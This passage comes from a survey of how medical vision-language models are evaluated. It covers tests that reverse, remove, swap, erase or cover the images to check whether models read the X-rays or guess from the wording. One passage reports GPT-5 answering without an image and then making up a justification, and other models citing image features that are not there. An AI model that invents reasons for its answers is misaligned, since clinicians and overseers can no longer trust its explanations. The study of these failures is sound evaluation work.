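All three are well above chance on average, though the first two are not far above it for pneumothorax. But choosing a label doesn't test whether a model connects the words in a report with the right direction of change.

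MS-CXR-T also has 361 pairs of sentences for testing how text encoders handle wording about change. On part of this set, *Unlocking the Power of Spatial and Temporal Information in Medical Multimodal Pre-training* (2024) reports scores of 78.8 and 81.4 on two measures for BioViL-T, compared with 69.5 and 68.9 for the older BioViL. BioViL-T's text encoder therefore captures a good deal about change, but the test uses no images.

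Ko, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays*, built sets of sentences that differ only in the change they describe. For one pair of X-rays, the options are "Right pneumothorax is improved", "Right pneumothorax is unchanged" and "Right pneumothorax is worsened". Each continues with "Consolidation is present", which replaces the report's statement that the consolidation was worsening. Without this replacement, a model might respond to the change in the consolidation instead of the pneumothorax.

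Their training method, TILA, uses reversed image pairs. It adds a second copy of SigLIP's loss, in which image pair $i$ appears in reverse order and meets every report $j$ in the batch. The sign that marks a match becomes

$$z_{ij}^{\text{rev}}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } i=j \text{ and report } i \text{ describes no change}\\-1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A report of a stable effusion should still match after the reversal, but a report of a growing one shouldn't. A model that only recognised the effusion would treat both orders alike, so its loss would be high whenever the report describes a change.

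TILA also uses the reversed order when it classifies a pair. In an invented example, a model gives "improved", "stable" and "worsened" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the normal order, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in reverse. Swapping "improved" and "worsened" in the second set gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average of the two sets is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the final answer is "improved".

A model that always answers "stable" is consistent under reversal, so consistency alone isn't enough. Ko and colleagues warn that a model can collapse into giving only this answer if training uses reversed pairs from the start, so they begin with ordinary training.

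TILA was tested on BioViL-T and ALTA, another model for paired X-rays. One measure, scored from 0 to 100, compares the words about change in the report a model retrieves with those in the correct report. On MIMIC-CXR, TILA raised this score from 15.7 to 17.1 for BioViL-T and from 14.7 to 16.0 for ALTA. These gains are small. Retraining BioViL-T with SigLIP's ordinary loss had already raised its score from 12.1 to 15.7.

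*CheXthought* (2026) tested the effect of order more directly in generative models. It gave MedGemma 1.5 and the paper's own model, CheXthought-VLM, series of X-rays from the same patient in the correct, reversed or random order, and counted how often each model described the course of the illness correctly.

| | Correct order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 1.5 | 59% | 43% | 24% |
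| CheXthought-VLM | 95% | 80% | 87% |

MedGemma 1.5 lost more than half of its correct answers when the order was reversed. We would expect this if it often based its answers on the typical course of an illness instead of comparing the images. Sellergren and colleagues also had MedGemma 1.5 classify the change in MS-CXR-T's image pairs as "improved", "stable" or "worsened". A good score on such a test could partly come from the same shortcut if one direction of change is more common for a given finding.

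CheXthought-VLM did much better. It failed on only 5% of cases in one order and 13% in the other, so if the same cases appeared in both orders, it was right both times on at least 82% of them. A model that ignored the order could not be right both times on a case with a real change. MedGemma 1.5's failure on reversed series therefore isn't a limit of generative models in general.

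## Medical questions and reports when the image is removed or changed

In visual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a question about an image. Early models often guessed from the question alone. If nearly every banana in the training photos was yellow, a model could answer "What colour is the banana?" without using the photo, and it would usually be right on the test photos too. Researchers responded by changing the datasets. VQA v2 (2017) paired many questions with two similar photos that call for different answers. VQA-CP (2018) re-split existing data so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing (Gurram, 2026, *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*).

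Models can guess the answers to medical questions in the same way. Gurram points out that most questions in the standard medical question sets are about findings that are present, so "Is there a polyp?" is a hint that there is one.

### Ignoring the image and misreading the sentence

A model that answers from the question makes a different mistake from one that overlooks the word "no", but the two can get the same score. Suppose a model has to judge two statements about two X-rays, one with consolidation and one without:

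| X-ray | Statement | Correct | Model that ignores the image | Model that ignores "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With consolidation | "There is consolidation" | true | true | true |
| With consolidation | "There is no consolidation" | false | false | true |
| Without consolidation | "There is consolidation" | false | true | false |
| Without consolidation | "There is no consolidation" | true | false | false |

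Both faulty models get two of the four right, but we can tell them apart by keeping the statement and swapping the X-ray. The model that ignores "no" always changes its answer, though in the wrong direction for the denial, while the model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both X-rays.

Blind baselines like those on SugarCrepe test the questions, whereas removing or changing the image tests whether a particular model uses it.

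### Six stress tests of leading models

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran six stress tests on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. The study covers six medical benchmarks, but most of the tests use NEJM and JAMA, two sets of multiple-choice questions named after medical journals. Each question includes a short patient description and one or more medical images.

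In the first test, they removed the images. These are the percentages correct on 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions (the NEJM figure for DeepSeek-VL2 with images comes from a larger set):

| | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
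| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

GPT-5 lost only four points on JAMA when the images were removed. The small drop may reflect the questions more than the model, because a doctor could also make a good guess at pneumonia from a fever and a productive cough. Using the patient's history isn't a shortcut in itself, but it becomes a problem when people take the score as a measure of how well a model reads scans.

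For the second test, Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone, such as "What is the diagnosis?" Each question had five options, so guessing would score about 20%. Without the image, GPT-5 and o3 each scored 37.7%, Gemini 37.1% and o4-mini 33.7%. GPT-5 answered 66 questions correctly, compared with about 35 expected from guessing, and that difference is too large to be luck. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned which diagnoses tend to be right or had seen the questions, many of which are online, during training.

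GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer without an image. Refusing would be the best response in a clinic, but the other models were following the prompts' instruction to reply only with an option. In a more worrying example, GPT-5 answered without the image and then made up a justification when asked for its reasons.

The third and fourth tests changed the answer options of the same 175 questions. The table shows GPT-5's results:

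| | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| Options in a new order | 32.0 | 70.9 |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 42.9 | 71.7 |
| One wrong option replaced by an unrelated one | 33.1 | 69.7 |
| Two replaced | 29.2 | 73.7 |
| Three replaced | 24.3 | 86.3 |
| All four replaced | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop from 37.7 to 32.0 after reordering as a sign that the model relied on the positions of the options, but this evidence is weak. The drop amounts to ten questions, and GPT-5 with the image gained eight questions from the same change, which they say may be random variation.

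Replacing the wrong options is more informative. When all of them came from other questions, GPT-5 did no better than guessing without the image, so the original options must have contained a clue. The model may have used them to recognise a question it had seen in training, or the wrong options may have made the right one easier to guess, as when a question writer starts from the correct diagnosis and adds similar ones. With the image, the score rose to 90.9%. GPT-5 could evidently use the image to reject unrelated diagnoses, even where it couldn't tell similar ones apart.

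Gu and colleagues say that the "Unknown" option raised every model's score, and that the models treated it as another wrong answer rather than a way to express uncertainty. But in their results, o3's score without the image fell from 37.7% to 34.3%. GPT-5's five-point gain is what we would expect from the change in format. A model that never chooses "Unknown" guesses among four options instead of five, which raises its expected score from 20% to 25%.

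The fifth test comes closest to showing whether the answer follows the image. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that fits a wrong option, making that option correct. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini, from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3 and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 36.7% to 41.7%.

The scores show that the models used the images, although Gu and colleagues see the drop in accuracy as a collapse. A model that ignored the images would give the same answers before and after the swap, so if it got 83.3% of the original versions right, it could get at most the remaining 16.7% of the swapped versions right. GPT-5 scored far higher, at 51.7%, and Gemini, o3 and o4-mini also exceeded the limits calculated the same way from their original scores. Accuracy may have dropped because some new images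 are harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and because the models may have remembered some of the original questions, which wouldn't help with the swapped ones.

In the sixth test, which used about 100 questions, every model except o4-mini was less accurate when asked to write out its reasoning. Gu and colleagues also read the explanations and found that models justified some correct answers with features that weren't in the image.

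To find out what the benchmarks measure, three clinicians rated each one on ten scales from 1 to 3, including whether a person could answer from the text alone and how many steps of reasoning the questions need. They rated NEJM high on both visual and reasoning demands. JAMA requires reasoning, but the text is mostly enough to answer its questions. VQA-RAD, PMC-VQA and MIMIC-CXR depend on the image but require little inference, and OmniMedVQA has low visual and reasoning demands. The ratings agree with the first test, in which most models' scores fell much more on NEJM than on JAMA. A high average over all these benchmarks could therefore hide a weakness in reading images.

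### How often the image changes a yes-or-no answer

In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the yes-or-no questions from three medical benchmarks, for 21 model-benchmark combinations. They compared results with the real image, no image, a black image and a random medical image from the same benchmark. The table shows percentages averaged over all 21 combinations. Confidence is the probability a model gave to its chosen answer.

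| | Accuracy | Confidence | Answered "yes" | Same answer as with the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 76.2 | 87.1 | 48.7 | 100 |
| No image | 54.4 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 60.4 |
| Black image | 54.0 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Random image | 56.0 | 90.1 | 29.4 | 61.9 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that about 60% of the answers stay the same without the image, and that the models remain confident. But that 60% is only about ten points above chance, because there are only two possible answers. If a model said "yes" to 48.7% of the questions with the image and to an unrelated 49.6% without it, half of its answers would still match.

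Because the answers are binary, the averages also determine how often the image helped and how often it hurt:

| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| Right with image | 45.5% | 30.7% |
| Wrong with image | 8.9% | 14.9% |

Adding the image changed the answer from wrong to right on 30.7% of the questions and from right to wrong on 8.9%, which gives the net gain of 21.8 points, so these models clearly use the image. But nearly two thirds of their errors with the image (14.9 of 23.8 points) were on questions they also got wrong without it. Wu and colleagues call such errors "stable wrongness". A common way to spot unreliable answers is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers match, but a model that makes the same guess every time passes that check.

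The confident answers to random images are less alarming than they seem, because "no" is a reasonable answer when a question about a pleural effusion is paired with a brain scan. The models answered "no" much more often with random images, but the test counts that answer as wrong if the original patient had an effusion.

Wu and colleagues propose using the image's influence on an answer to warn that the answer may be wrong. Their method compares the model's support for an answer when it has the real image with its support when the image is missing, black, noisy or blurred. A small classifier turns the differences into a risk score. The score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.736, compared with 0.555 to 0.575 for methods based on repeated answers. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on questions with known answers from the same benchmark, so a hospital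 would need its own labelled cases.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

A random image can make the original question meaningless. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by replacing each chest X-ray with one from another patient. They took questions a model had answered correctly with the original X-ray and tested each with two replacements, one with the same label for the finding in question and one with the opposite label. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second.

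| | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

(Gemma's difference doesn't exactly match its two rates because it comes from slightly fewer questions.) A perfect reader would have a difference of 100, and a system that gives the same answer for every image would have a difference of 0.

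LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. A bias like this could explain why it never selected "No consolidation" in CXR-ContraBench, although that test used a different format. Mistral-Small-4 changed some answers, but about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so the changes didn't track the finding.

The first three models kept about half of their right answers when the new X-ray should have reversed them. RAD-DINO, an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding, also kept 40% of its answers, although it never receives the question and so can't guess from the wording. Poor recognition and faulty labels must account for its unchanged answers and probably account for many of the other models' too, so those models didn't necessarily ignore the image half the time.

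Lotfinia and colleagues also tested language models that received only the question. One of them, a text-only MedGemma with 27 billion parameters, scored 55.3% on all 2,548 questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4 (46.6%). On the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on these questions, so accuracy on them can't show whether a model reads X-rays.

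Lotfinia and colleagues' results also show why removing the image is a poor way to rank models. Without an image, Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen3-VL-32B answered and kept 64.3% of its right answers. This makes Qwen seem much less dependent on the image than Gemma, but the gap between them was modest in the swaps. Whether a model refuses to answer is separate from how much it depends on the image, as it was for GPT-4o in the stress tests. When the models were shown a photograph of a cat, Gemma mostly declined to answer on the ground that the image showed no chest.

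Three radiologists read altered and unaltered images for comparison with the systems. The two who read a balanced set of 200 cases got 86.0% and 82.0% right, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The radiologists lost points partly because their answers were compared with labels from other radiologists' reports.

### Similar-looking wrong images and the CORAL training method

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) replaced each question's image with the most similar image, as judged by CLIP, whose stored answer differed from the correct one. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 500 questions from each of ten benchmarks. The swap lowered scores by at most 6.5 percentage points on the medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on the general ones.

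A model that read the new image correctly should lose many points, because its answer would no longer match the original answer. The small loss on medical images suggests that the models often couldn't detect the difference or didn't use it. But medical images added little to these models' scores in the first place. In a separate test on four medical benchmarks, replacing the image with plain grey lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by only 13 points.

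The matching procedure also doesn't guarantee that the original question has a different answer for the new image, because the new image's stored answer may belong to a different question. For example, if the original question asked about an effusion and the stored answer "liver" came from a question about organs, the new image could still show an effusion. Some of the image pairs that Zafar and colleagues collected for training had a similarity of 1.00, which suggests that the pictures were almost identical.

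They used those pairs to train CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. CORAL's reward for an answer is

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{right answer for the real image}]+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{different answer for the similar image}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that always answers from the question can earn at most 1, and one that also changes its answer can earn 1.5. The reward doesn't check whether the answer for the similar image is right.

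The next table compares CORAL with the original model and with two versions that other researchers trained with rewards only for correct answers. All four answered the same 400 questions. "Shuffled" means the image was cut into small patches, which were put back in random order.

| | Real image | Shuffled | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 43.8 | 34.5 |
| Rewarded on text questions | 56.3 | 45.8 | 47.0 |
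| Rewarded on image questions | 58.8 | 48.8 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 46.8 | 50.8 |

The version rewarded on image questions lost only four points when the image was missing. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* warns that rewarding only the final answer can make a model use the image less. The table is consistent with that warning, although the original model may have scored so low without an image partly because it declined to answer.

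CORAL was the most accurate with the real image, but its accuracy without an image rose more, by 16 points. It also kept the same answer for 70% of the shuffled images, compared with 52% for the original model, which Zafar and colleagues report as an unfavourable result. They put more weight on a drop, from 14% to 6%, in cases where a model was wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one. Some of that drop occurred because CORAL changed its answers less often, and a model that gives the same answer both times can't produce such a case. Some of the training and test questions also came from the same benchmarks, including PMC-VQA, where accuracy rose the most.

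So CORAL seems to answer these questions better without relying more on the image. Gurram added a similar training signal to another model, but this did not reliably make it more sensitive to the finding. That model already distinguished the swapped images from the real ones easily, so the extra signal rarely had anything to correct.

### Erasing the finding from the image

Even two similar X-rays differ in many ways besides the finding, whereas a counterfactual image changes only the detail that decides the answer. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses such images for five subjects, including objects with missing parts and brain scans with a tumour region copied from another type of MRI. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on the altered versions. Only one of the five subjects is medical, and it tests whether a model notices the mismatch between MRI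 types, not whether it can make a diagnosis. The prompts also reminded the models of what is usually true before asking the question.

The newest models in any of these tests are the nine that Gurram ran on 31 October 2026. The images came from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, CT and MRI, and specialists had already outlined the lesions. Gurram prepared several versions:

1. In the erased version, software removes the lesion and fills the area with plausible tissue.
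2. In the control version, the software fills an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion intact.
3. Unedited images without a lesion show how often a model reports one in a healthy patient.

The model then answers a question such as "Is there a breast mass?" It can also refer the case to a specialist. Gurram's main measure is

$$\text{ESG}=P(\text{denies or refers}\mid\text{erased})-P(\text{denies or refers}\mid\text{control})$$

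A model scores 0 if it answers from the question alone or if it reports no lesion whenever it detects an edit. The first two columns below give the percentage of images for which a model reported the finding.

| | Erased | Healthy | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.1 | 9.0 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.9 | 23.6 | 0.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.9 | 27.8 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6 | 27.8 | 0.27 |
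| MedScope-4B (Gurram's model) | 9.6 | 7.6 | 0.76 |

Gurram concludes that the leading models often answer from the question instead of the image. The middle column gives reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. If the wording alone caused the false reports, GPT-6 Astra should have made them about as often for healthy images, but it made them half as often. The comparison is rough because the mix of image types differs between the two groups. Still, something in the erased images seems to have made the models more likely to report a lesion.

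That could be a trace of the disease itself. Two trainee physicians looked at 32 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and they still reported the finding in 35 of their 64 readings. The software erased only the outlined area, and a mass, for example, can distort the tissue around it. The physicians also reported findings in many of the lesion-free chest X-rays, so their errors add to the uncertainty.

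The erasures worked best in colonoscopy, where the physicians reported a polyp about as rarely in erased images as in healthy ones, though each saw only six erased images. The nine leading models together reported 45% of 83 erased polyps, after finding 96% of them in the original images. This is the best evidence in the study that current models report findings without seeing them. In the ten erased images of all types in which neither physician saw anything, the models reported the erased finding 26% of the time. Gurram also tested three of the models on a smaller set of cases with more cautious prompts, more reasoning and higher image resolution, and they still reported 37% to 66% of the erased lesions.

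MedScope-4B had an advantage on this test because Gurram trained it on images erased with the same software. On a subset of the cases, its ESG was 0.66 and 0.64 with two editing tools that Gurram hadn't used in training. The model also missed all 48 pneumothoraxes in a collection from outside its training data, which had included only four images of the condition. After Gurram added more patients with pneumothorax to every stage of training, it detected 53 of 100 cases in new patients. A low rate of false reports is of little use if the model achieves it by reporting that findings rare in its training data are absent.

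### Written reports and the SHOVIR benchmark

When a model writes a report, there is no question to hint at the answer, but the model can still rely on what reports usually contain. Standard scores compare the generated report with the radiologist's. On one such measure, which uses RadGraph's labels and gives 1 for a perfect match, Gu and colleagues report 0.140 for GPT-5 and 0.273 for the specialised model MedVersa. Neither score measures whether a correct statement came from the X-ray.

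Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) test this in *SHOVIR* by covering parts of the image. They use X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR on which boxes mark the findings, and they added a disease label to each box. They have a model write one report from the original X-ray and another with a box covered, then compare the two reports disease by disease.

A model may correctly report both an enlarged heart and a pleural effusion on an X-ray. If the effusion is then covered and the second report still mentions it, this counts as a direct shortcut. If the heart is covered instead and the second report omits the effusion, which is still visible, this counts as a contextual shortcut.

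Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that the frequency of shortcuts varied greatly with both the model and the dataset. The models that wrote the best reports weren't necessarily the ones whose statements depended most on the marked regions. Choosing a model by its report score could therefore favor one whose reports are convincing but depend only weakly on the image.

Neither kind of shortcut is always a mistake. A large effusion can push the heart to one side, so a careful reader might infer the effusion even with the fluid covered. Radiologists also use one finding as evidence for another, and an enlarged heart makes fluid in the chest more likely. Separately, covering part of the image could disturb a model's output for reasons unrelated to the disease, because a blacked-out area is unlike anything in normal X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues checked for this in their audit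 by also covering an area of the same size elsewhere.

Covering the finding can reveal a shortcut that removing or swapping the whole image would miss. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) explains that many patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let the trapped air out. A model that reports a pneumothorax whenever it sees a drain depends on the image, and it would do well in a swap test because drains tend to appear in images labelled as pneumothorax and not in others. With the trapped air covered and the drain still visible, the model will still report a pneumothorax. Writing "no pneumothorax" would also be wrong, because nobody can rule one out with that part of the lung covered.
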